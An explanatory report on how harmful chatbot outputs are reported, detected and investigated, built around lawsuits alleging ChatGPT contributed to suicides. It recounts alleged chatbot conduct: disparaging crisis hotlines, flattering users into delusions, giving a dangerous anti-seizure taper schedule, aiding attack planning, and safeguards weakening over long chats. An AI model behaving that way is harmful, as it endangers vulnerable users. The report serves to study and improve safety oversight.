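# Reporting, Investigating and Fixing Harmful Chatbot Outputs

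## What counts as a harmful chatbot incident

A chatbot is a program that answers a person's messages in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which are statistical systems that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. People use them for homework and computer code, and also talk to them about illness, grief and thoughts of suicide. Some users and families now say that the replies caused harm. A harmful chatbot incident is an event in which someone alleges that a chatbot's output or design contributed to harm. The definition requires only an allegation because much of the public record consists of complaints, news stories and company statements that no court has tested.

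To deal with an incident, someone has to notice the harm, save the conversation, judge whether the chatbot helped cause the harm, and change the product. Companies do most of this in private, though courts and legislatures have begun to force them to disclose some of it.

### One case and who knew what

Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025, aged 24. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), the mother alleges that Alice first used ChatGPT in 2023 to fix computers and gaming consoles, and began writing to it about suicidal thoughts a year later. The chatbot at first pointed her to crisis hotlines. Later, her mother alleges, it criticised the hotlines and Alice's partner, and urged her to keep talking. Alice mentioned her suicidal thoughts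 more than a dozen times, and her mother says OpenAI's safety systems never sent a conversation to a human reviewer or ended one. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the version of ChatGPT Alice used is no longer available.

Alice knew what she had written and how she felt, but she could not see whether an automated check had flagged her messages. Her mother knew her life offline and found the conversations only when she searched her daughter's devices after the death, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI*, a statement from lawyers on the mother's side. OpenAI would ordinarily have held the conversation log (the stored record of what both sides wrote) and any analysis its systems had made of it, which can be detailed. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued in 2025, OpenAI's systems had classified 377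 messages as self-harm content, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Unless the law requires a company to report a death, regulators may not learn of it until the newspapers do, which can take months. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of documents about harm from AI, dates the Carrier case to July 2, 2025 (*Incident 1535*, 2026). Public reporting on the lawsuit began on June 11, 2026, more than eleven months later.

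A chatbot's developer trains the model, and its operator offers the chatbot to users. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, but many companion and role-play sites rent a model from another developer. On those sites, the operator has the log and the developer knows how it trained the model, so neither has all the information.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on all the text so far, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same message can therefore produce a hotline number one time and something much worse the next. A screenshot of a harmful reply shows that the reply was possible, but not whether it occurs once in three tries or once in a million.

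Several things besides the user's message shift the probabilities. One is the model version, which a company can replace while keeping the product's name. Another is a set of hidden instructions that the operator places before the conversation, for example to set a friendly tone or rule out a subject. Many products also store notes from earlier chats and add them to the model's input as "memory". The input also includes the whole conversation so far, including the chatbot's replies, so if it has agreed with a user fifty times, all of those replies are part of the input for the next one.

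This last point matters because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Sycophancy may amount to undeserved praise for a poem in a short exchange, but it can compound over a long one.

Operators usually add a safety classifier, a separate model that scores messages or conversations for signs of risk. The operator decides whether a high score leads to a crisis number, a human reviewer, an end to the chat, or nothing. Kristie Carrier complains about both the chatbot's replies and the lack of any human response to them.

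### The kinds of harm

In the Carrier case and many others, the allegation is that a chatbot encouraged self-harm. Carrier's lawyers counted 18 similar suits gathered in one California proceeding by June 2026, all from families of people who had died by suicide or attempted it. Encouragement ranges from agreeing that a user's situation is hopeless to talking the user out of seeking help.

Reinforcing delusions is a different mechanism that can lead to the same harm. A user brings a false belief and the chatbot elaborates on it. The family of Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old woman in Alabama, alleges that long exchanges with the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT fostered delusions and led to her suicide, according to *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Contributed to Alabama Woman's Suicide* (2026), an entry in a monitor run by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development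 (OECD).

In one recent allegation of dangerous medical advice, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

Sexual content involving minors covers two situations that need different safeguards. A chatbot may hold a sexual conversation with a child, or it may play a sexualised child for a user of any age. Checking the user's age helps only with the first situation. The AI Incident Database has a record under *Vulnerable chatbot users* about at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promoted eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualisation of minors. Several companies hosted them, and the underlying models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

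When a chatbot helps someone commit violence, the person injured is usually not the user. In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. A manifesto attributed to him described using ChatGPT to plan the attack, according to a record in the AI Incident Database's *Chatbots*. The victims of such an attack don't have the conversation, and the attacker, who does, has good reason to keep quiet about it.

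### One bad answer, or months of conversation

The epilepsy complaint centres on one piece of advice, a schedule that a neurologist could read and judge dangerous or not. Much of the self-harm and delusion litigation does not centre on a document like this.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents his family, alleges that ChatGPT drew him unprompted into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. A reviewer who read almost any one of those exchanges alone might see a teenager discussing philosophy. His father describes "a few conversations" over three months, while one of the family's lawyers describes months of them. Investigators would need the chat log to determine how frequent they were.

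A classifier that scores each message separately can miss harm of this kind, and so can a safety test that grades one answer to one question. Such harm also changes the legal argument. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) challenges OpenAI's design decisions and alleges that the company built GPT-4o to encourage engagement, be sycophantic and imitate human affectations. If this is true, removing the worst few messages would not have removed the cause.

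### Three definitions

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its working definition includes both events that caused real-world harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Much of the disagreement elsewhere is about whether near misses should count.

The AI Incident Database uses the word "incident" because "accident" and "malfunction" leave out intentional harm and "hazard" does not describe an event, according to its report *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules. It defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. To decide whether a system is implicated, editors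 ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They do not rule on whether the allegation is true.

An event counts as "near harm" only if something outside the system, rather than a built-in safeguard, prevented the injury. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. A false or offensive chatbot reply is not enough on its own. Editors also look for factors such as a user's reliance on the reply, repeated harmful interaction or psychological injury.

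The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The listed harms are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to one of these harms is a hazard.

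The EU AI Act defines only a "serious incident", a term that has legal force because it triggers a duty to report. The definition excludes near misses because an incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

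The table applies the three definitions to the Carrier case, a real rescue, and two invented events. In the rescue, a teenage hiker in British Columbia needed a helicopter after reportedly following directions from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The hiker is assumed to have been unhurt. Neither real event happened in the EU, so the last column shows only whether each event fits the Act's wording.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU AI Act |
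|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Carrier's death | Incident, on the allegation alone | Incident, if the chats led to the death even indirectly | Serious incident, on the same condition |
| Hiker rescued after following chatbot directions | Incident, as near harm | Hazard | Not a serious incident |
| Dangerous reply that the operator's own filter blocks | Usually not near harm | Hazard at most | Not a serious incident |
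| Wrong medical answer that nobody acts on | Usually an "issue" or a product error | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Not a serious incident |

Carrier's death fits all three wordings, but the database requires only a documented allegation, while the OECD and the EU require that the chatbot led to the death, which is disputed. In practice, the OECD's monitor labels cases before such disputes are settled, so its "incident" label is not evidence of causation. Language models sort its news stories automatically, and the generated note on the Madison case states that use of ChatGPT "directly led" to harm, just below a summary that attributes this claim to the family. One of the models the OECD lists for this sorting is GPT-4o, the model the family is suing over.

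Of the events in the table, a blocked reply is the least likely to reach a public record, though the operator may know more about it than about any other. There is a fair case for excluding blocked replies from a legal reporting duty, because a company must be able to tell when it has to report, and a rule that covered every intercepted reply would overwhelm the authority with reports. But blocked replies show where a model fails before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, and that no widely adopted system does so for AI.

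### One incident or thousands

If a new model version gives a dangerous reply in one of every 100,000 conversations, and users hold ten million conversations a day, that one fault produces about 100 dangerous replies a day. Most may do no damage. An engineer would call this one problem, a doctor would count the people hurt, and a lawyer would count claimants. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved the question of whether a recurring failure, or one model's harm spread over many people, should be counted once or many times.

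In the AI Incident Database, a "variant" is a separate event involving the same system and much the same causes and harms as a known incident. Editors can group it under the earlier record. The database introduced the category because some systems produce many incidents. Editors may still open a new record where grouping would hide distinct people or places, as they have with deaths. Raine's death has a separate record from that of Austin Gordon, a Colorado man, although both records list GPT-4o.

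So incidents vary enormously in size. Carrier's death counts as one incident, and so do the 10,000 chatbots. OpenAI's disclosure about its users' mental health is also one incident. By the company's own estimate, hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence on the chatbot. The same incident record includes press reports of users who were hospitalised or died.

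The OECD's monitor can count one incident twice or several incidents as one. It collects news about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to show up as a separate event. That is probably why the Raine case seems to appear twice, in August as *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) and in November, when OpenAI's denial made news, as *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025). Another entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Fatal Incidents*, combines cases of suicide, homicide and psychosis.

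A rising total in either collection may therefore reflect more harm, more lawsuits, more press interest or a change in filing habits. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating their counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. For a chatbot, that would mean the number of users or conversations for each model version, which the companies that run the chatbots hold.

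## How harms are noticed, and why many are missed

An operator can learn of a harmful conversation from the user, from a relative or doctor, from its own software, or from the news. The user sees the conversation firsthand but often can't be relied on to report harm. For example, a person whom a chatbot has talked into a delusion is unlikely to complain, because the replies seem right to them.

### Reports from users

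ChatGPT users can report a reply by pressing the thumbs-down icon under it, tapping "Select an issue", choosing "Safety or Legal concern" and following the prompts, according to OpenAI's help pages. Anthropic also has a thumbs-down button and takes reports by email, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), a third-party record of the company's terms.

The report button works best for harm that a user can recognise in a single reply, such as a dangerous dose or a sexual remark to a child. It also shows the company which message the complaint is about. When harm builds over months, there may be no single reply to report.

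OpenAI also has a web form, *Report Content*, for "potential policy violations or illegal content". OpenAI asks for web addresses where available, a declaration that the report is truthful and, for illegal content, an explanation of why it is illegal. According to Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, the French company has a similar form for its chatbot and requires the address of the conversation.

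These forms suit material that someone has published, such as a shared chat or a custom chatbot. The address of a private chat normally opens only for the account holder. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* explains that anyone with a shared link can report the chat without signing in. A worried friend who received the link can therefore report it, but a parent with no link and no access to a dead child's account cannot.

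People who use the web form should receive an acknowledgement. OpenAI promises in *Transparency & content moderation* to review reports as quickly as possible and to tell the reporter, "as appropriate", whether it took enforcement action. The actions it lists, which include warnings, account restrictions and limits on sharing, all deal with what a user did or posted. Someone hurt by a chatbot's reply would presumably want the company to change the chatbot, but OpenAI does not promise to tell them whether it has. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, studied ChatGPT's reporting system and concluded that it fell short of baseline expectations, according to MLex's *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*.

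Users can describe what happened at greater length in a support ticket or an email than in a form. OpenAI offers both to users appealing a ban or other penalty. But support staff also handle lost passwords and billing, so a report of psychological harm may go no further unless the person who opens it recognises it as one and passes it to the safety team.

### Families and clinicians

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her mother, Laura Reiley, knew she was struggling. In the autumn of 2024, Rottenberg complained of anxiety and poor sleep, which her parents put down to job hunting. By Thanksgiving, she was using the word "depression".

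Families notice changes in sleep, mood and behaviour that chatbot companies cannot see, but like Kristie Carrier, they may not read the conversation until after the user has died. A report is then too late to protect the user, though it may still protect others.

Clinicians can spot patterns that a single family can't, such as three patients admitted in one month with delusions about the same chatbot. But they know only what patients disclose, and confidentiality limits what they can pass on. Company forms for reporting policy violations are also poorly suited to reporting suspected side effects. Even for medicines, which have dedicated reporting systems, doctors report only a fraction of suspected reactions.

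### Automated detection

Software can scan the conversations of people who would never report anything. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated checks on what users write and upload and on what the model replies. The tools listed in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Anthropic uses versions of its Claude model as classifiers. Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for a different type of violation.

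Sidhu and colleagues describe such checks as layered. Fast filters screen messages during the chat, and slower, more expensive classifiers examine whatever the fast ones flag. Periodic reviews of pooled logs can then reveal failures that the real-time filters missed.

Classifiers can detect an explicit statement of suicidal intent more easily than danger that shows only over a long conversation. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had improved ChatGPT's recognition of subtle warning signs in such conversations. Harm is harder to detect when a chatbot keeps agreeing with a user's grand theory of physics, because neither the user nor the chatbot might write anything that breaks a policy.

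Sidhu and colleagues cite some evidence from computing on how much automated monitors miss. In an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, which businesses rent to run AI models, humans rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. A typical incident in these services is a slow or failing system. Customers notice the problem, want it fixed and complain, and an engineer can confirm the fault.

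The finding suggests that automated monitoring is not enough even where failures are fairly easy to measure. But the 38.3% figure should not be applied to psychological harm. When a chatbot flatters someone into a crisis, the service is running normally, and the user may not complain because they are pleased with it or have died. The figure also covers only detected incidents, and nobody knows how many incidents of psychological harm go undetected.

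### How common the warning signs are

The best-known figures on users in distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group.

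To make the estimates, OpenAI described each kind of conversation in detailed guides, asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and measured how often such conversations appeared in real traffic. It called the result an "initial analysis" and gave no sample size, margin of error or accuracy rate for the detection system. It also warned that because these signs are so rare, small differences in method can change the numbers significantly.

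The percentages describe users, not harm done by the chatbot. Some people in any large population are suicidal or psychotic. Many of those counted may have been so before they opened ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them.

OpenAI does not seem to have published newer rates. An April 2026 article in the health publication STAT, excerpted in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026), still used the 2025 rates and a figure of 800 million weekly users. Together, these give 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. By September 2026 OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, a test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is an arm of the advocacy group Common Sense Media. If the rates have not changed, the weekly totals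 are now at least 1.5 million and 700,000.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Those are large numbers of people but tiny fractions of all users, which makes accurate detection difficult. Suppose a classifier checks a million users in a week, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, show signs of suicidal planning. Suppose also that it has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the people who show the signs, and 99% specificity, meaning it leaves 99% of the others unflagged.

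Suppose a detector screens one million users, 1,500 of whom should be flagged. If it catches 90% of them, it flags 1,350 and misses 150. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, that adds 9,985 people, so only about 12% of its 11,335 flags are correct. OpenAI makes the same point about medical tests. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

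An operator can improve that figure with a better classifier or a stricter threshold. The table compares three hypothetical settings, each for a million users.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 |
| 90% and 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% | 150 |
| 60% and 99.95% | 900 | about 500 | 64% | 600 |

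Achieving the results in the middle row would require a better classifier. An operator might get the results in the bottom row by tightening the threshold on the existing one. Reviewers would then have far fewer false alarms to read, but the classifier would miss four times as many people in danger.

With a billion weekly users, the setting in the top row would produce about 11.3 million flags a week. Reviewing each for five minutes would take about 23,600 people working 40 hours a week. OpenAI describes the group that reviews possible notices to parents as a small team. OpenAI almost certainly doesn't send reviewers every conversation with a possible sign of risk, so software must make most of the decisions about who gets human attention.

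A second automated check on the flagged conversations would remove some false alarms, but perhaps fewer than calculated if both checks make the same mistakes. For example, both could wrongly flag a novelist's dialogue about suicide. Reviewers who see seven false alarms for every real case may also start to dismiss real cases too quickly.

Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. When OpenAI had clinicians rate whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Deciding whether a user is in danger is a different task, but it also requires clinical judgment based only on text.

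### What happens after a flag

Flagging a message protects users only if it leads to action. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI failed to act on the 377 messages that its systems had flagged, and OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. A single flag is weak evidence, but hundreds on one account are much stronger. A system that scores each message but never adds up the scores would not use that stronger evidence.

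OpenAI introduced notices to parents in September 2025, the month after the Raines' lawsuit made news. According to the Indonesian edition of the announcement, OpenAI's *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), a parent and a teenager first link their accounts. If software detects potential self-harm, trained staff review the situation, and if they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone alert. It shares only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe. In July 2026 the company began to extend the notices to other situations, including when it bans a teenager's account for violent activity. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, which announced a new teen mode that August, added eating disorders to these situations.

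OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announces a feature that lets adults name one person for the company to notify if it has a serious concern about self-harm. The contact must accept within a week. If software detects such a concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the conversation, and OpenAI aims to finish that review in under an hour. Any message to the contact gives the general reason, without chat details, and encourages them to check in.

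The scheme is optional, and people who hide their distress from everyone they know may be the least likely to sign up. Rottenberg might have been one of them. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* cautions that the scheme is not an emergency service.

OpenAI contacts the police mainly when a user threatens someone else. Under its April 2026 policy, reviewers first judge a flagged conversation in context, and staff investigate the more serious cases using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies law enforcement if it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It does not require the user to have named a target, a method and a time.

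For people who may harm themselves, the policy describes crisis resources, notices to parents and the trusted contact. tech360.tv, relaying a Futurism report, attributed the lack of police referrals in self-harm cases to privacy. OpenAI launched parental controls while still working out when to call emergency services for a teenager whose parent it could not reach. An adult who has not named a trusted contact may therefore get only a hotline number.

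Anthropic has also reported a user to the police. According to Common Dreams, which cited The San Francisco Standard, the user had told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic did not hand over the chats, which protected the user's privacy but left the police to rely on the company's reading of how serious the threat was. This trade-off is one of several privacy problems with monitoring.

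### A test of the parent alerts

In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute published one of the few outside tests of escalation. Its testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour at a time. None of these conversations triggered an alert to a parent account. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a teenager's messages are.

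Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that, in the same assessment, the system sent two alerts across 450 test prompts. Not all of the other 448 prompts called for a separate alert. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the 450 warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number, which is a lower bar than telling a parent. One alert could also reasonably cover several prompts in the same conversation.

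OpenAI disputed the findings. It said linking accounts can take several hours because it must check that the adult is the parent, and that much of the testing took place before the controls were fully active. It has committed to notifying parents in less than an hour once accounts are linked. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours without producing an alert. That weakens OpenAI's explanation but does not refute it, since "several hours" can be more than three. Repeating the test on accounts linked a week earlier, with no sensitive history, would show whether the linking delay explains the missing alerts.

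If alerts do depend on a user's history, base rates may be the reason, since waiting for signs to accumulate is a sensible way to cut false alarms. That approach would suit a case like Raine's, with hundreds of flagged messages, but it would miss a teenager who opens a new account in a crisis.

The alerts also depend on ChatGPT treating the user as a teenager. OpenAI estimates age partly from how people use the product, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists figures the institute wanted OpenAI to disclose, including how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take and how often the system fails to send one. Only OpenAI can supply these figures, because outside testers do not know how many real teenagers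 needed an alert.

### Journalists and public databases

Much of what the public knows about these harms comes from the press. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviews news stories about people whose mental health deteriorated around the time they used a chatbot. Of the 214 articles screened from Google searches, the review includes 71, published between September 2025 and January 2026, which describe 36 separate cases.

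Of the 71 news articles about psychiatric harm linked to chatbots, 61 described an outcome that could be coded. The outcome was suicide in 35 of those and psychiatric hospitalisation in 12. ChatGPT appeared in 51 of the 71. These figures count articles rather than cases, so a death covered by ten newspapers counts ten times. They cannot show that most psychiatric harm from chatbots is fatal, or that ChatGPT is more dangerous than its rivals. ChatGPT has more users, and some of the searches used to find the articles were for phrases such as "ChatGPT suicide".

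Which harms researchers find in news articles depends partly on which ones reporters cover. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Chung and colleagues point out that a lawsuit gives a reporter a story, named parties and documents, often including the chats. Deaths are more likely to lead to lawsuits than lesser harms are. A man who recovers after two weeks in hospital with delusions may prefer to keep it private. Among the articles with a known severity, 19 of the 21 about minors described a fatal outcome, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults under 65. This difference probably reflects which stories get published more than how chatbots affect children.

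The articles also leave out much of what an investigator would need. Only four of the 71 explicitly mentioned another possible explanation for what happened, and more than half gave no information about the person's psychiatric history. Chat logs or screenshots were the most common evidence, in 34 of 61 coded articles, and police or medical records were the main evidence in one.

Journalism can still catch harms that companies miss or do not disclose. A reporter can compare several families' accounts and question a company that has ignored a complaint. Of the 60 articles that described the company's response, 27 mentioned that it had announced safety updates. The coverage did not necessarily cause these updates, since many of the companies were also facing lawsuits.

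Public databases reflect much of the press's choice of what to cover. The OECD's monitor works from news stories. The AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public and runs a leaderboard of submitters to encourage them, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. The AIAAIC Repository, an independent collection of AI incidents and controversies, takes public submissions too. None of the three can order a company to hand over a log. If a family keeps a hospital admission private, and there is no lawsuit or news story, the case probably won't appear in any of them.

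## Keeping the evidence and reproducing the output

Before fixing a harmful chatbot reply, engineers try to reproduce it. In a procedure called replay, they run the logged conversation through the model many times and count how often a similar reply appears. If they skip this step and the reply doesn't reappear after an update, they can't tell whether the update fixed the problem or the reply was always rare.

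### What an investigator needs

The most important record is the full conversation log. Every earlier message can be part of the model's input, so an excerpt containing only the harmful reply and the question before it may leave out most of what produced the reply.

The operator's hidden instructions and any notes in memory belong in the record too. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes another kind of hidden text, "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT can use in later chats. A separate model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests they scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes. If a mistaken note leads ChatGPT to treat a user strangely, an investigator who has only the chat log won't find the reason.

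Investigators also need the exact model version and the sampling settings, which control how random the replies are. They need the user's experiment group because companies often try a change on a fraction of their users first, so two people who open the same app at the same moment may get different models or hidden instructions. The time of each message lets engineers match the conversation to the company's record of updates.

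Classifier scores show whether the safety software detected the danger. If the score was high and nobody acted, the company needs to fix its escalation process, and a better classifier won't help much.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies log inputs, outputs, model versions and configuration, and keep a dated record of changes to training, safety filters and access to tools. They also recommend tamper-evident records, which let anyone checking them detect later edits. These are especially useful in chatbot cases because the company that holds the log may also be the defendant.

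A role-play site that rents its model can replay a conversation only while the developer still offers that version.

### Fields in the report forms

Several organisations have designed forms for reporting AI incidents. Few of the forms have fields for the evidence that replay requires.

The OECD's form is for anyone, including members of the public. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects the form's 29 criteria from 88 found in four existing systems. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The system's name and version are optional, as are "steps to reproduce the incident". That is reasonable, because a bereaved parent filling in the form may have no way of knowing the version. A government that used the form for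 companies could make more fields mandatory.

In *AI Incidents*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose what a mandatory incident report should contain. Companies would have to submit a system card, a model card and a datasheet, which are standard documents describing the system, the model and its training data. These would help an investigator understand the product, but they contain nothing about a particular conversation. Dixon and Frase expect some facts to emerge only later, and they recommend that an independent agency, similar to the one that investigates transport accidents in the United States, look for them.

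The EU has two forms. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025) is a draft for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes some uses of AI in areas such as hiring and education. It has fields for a serial number, a batch number and a firmware version, which would suit physical products. It also has a field for the software version and free-text boxes for what went wrong and the likely cause, but none for a conversation log, a prompt or memory. The rules for many high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

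The Commission published the other form on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form is for developers of the general-purpose models that the EU considers capable of causing large-scale harm. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists the required information, including the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs used and any safeguards that failed. An initial report needs only a description of the available evidence, and the full analysis can come later.

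| Evidence | OECD | CSET | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation log | As supporting material | No field | No field | Relevant inputs and outputs |
| Model version | Optional | In the model card | Software version | Model involved |
| Hidden instructions and memory | No field | No field | No field | Possibly, as inputs |
| Sampling settings and experiment group | No field | No field | No field | Only as contributing factors |
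| Classifier scores | No field | Existing safeguards, in general terms | No field | Safeguards that failed |
| Time | Date of first occurrence, optional | Start and end dates | Dates of incident and detection | Start and end dates |
| Steps to reproduce | Optional | No field | No field | No field |

Sidhu and colleagues point out that experts disagree about whether an incident report should contain enough information to work out the cause or just alert an authority to an incident worth investigating. A short form is enough for an alert, and people are more likely to complete it. But an alert is of little use if the company has deleted the log by the time an investigator asks for it, so even a short form should have a box to confirm that someone has saved the records.

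### Why a reply may not recur

Even with a complete record, the same input can produce a different reply, mainly because the program draws each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The program raises each token's probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 they become about 99% and 1%, and at a temperature of 2 they become 75% and 25%.

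Even at a temperature of zero, where the program always takes the most likely token, the same input often gives different replies. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, investigated the reason in 2025. It ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), an account of the work by the software vendor Morph.

In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the lab's explanation that the main cause is the varying load on the server. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change the order in which the computer adds up numbers, and because computers round as they go, the order can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, then add another 0.4 and get 100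 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

The lab also wrote code that does the calculations the same way whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 outputs then matched. Morph puts the extra computing at about 34%. That would be expensive for a service with a billion users but trivial for an investigation of one conversation.

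In an ordinary chatbot, random sampling probably causes far more variation than batching does. But the lab's experiment implies that even an operator who saved the conversation, the settings and the random numbers behind each draw could get different wording when the servers are busier. Investigators should therefore count replies with the same harmful content rather than look for an exact match.

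Updates are another reason a reply may not recur. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025, and by May 2026 the default was GPT-5.5 Instant. Companies usually announce a new model, but they can change hidden instructions or a filter without telling anyone. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that classifiers had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block content, and says the company was adjusting the thresholds. After such a change, the model may still produce the harmful reply while the filter stops it from reaching the user, so engineers need to run a replay both with and without the filter.

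Memory also makes it hard for outsiders to check a report. A journalist who types a dead user's last question into a new account is testing a chatbot that has none of the user's history.

### Long conversations

Long conversations can weaken a chatbot's safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged this in August 2025, writing that as an exchange grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, the chatbot recommends a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but much later in the exchange it may give a reply that its safeguards should have prevented. Kristie Carrier alleges a similar change in how ChatGPT responded to her daughter.

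OpenAI has since claimed that GPT-5, after an update in October 2025, was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026 OpenAI announced further gains on internal tests in which the danger became clear only gradually. Safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several chats, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

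OpenAI gave no starting rates for the May tests, but the 50% figure puts an upper limit on them. If safe responses became one and a half times as common, they made up at most two-thirds of responses before the update, because the new rate can't exceed 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, they made up at most half. So before the update, at least a third of the responses in those tests were not the ones OpenAI wanted, months after it reported 95% reliability.

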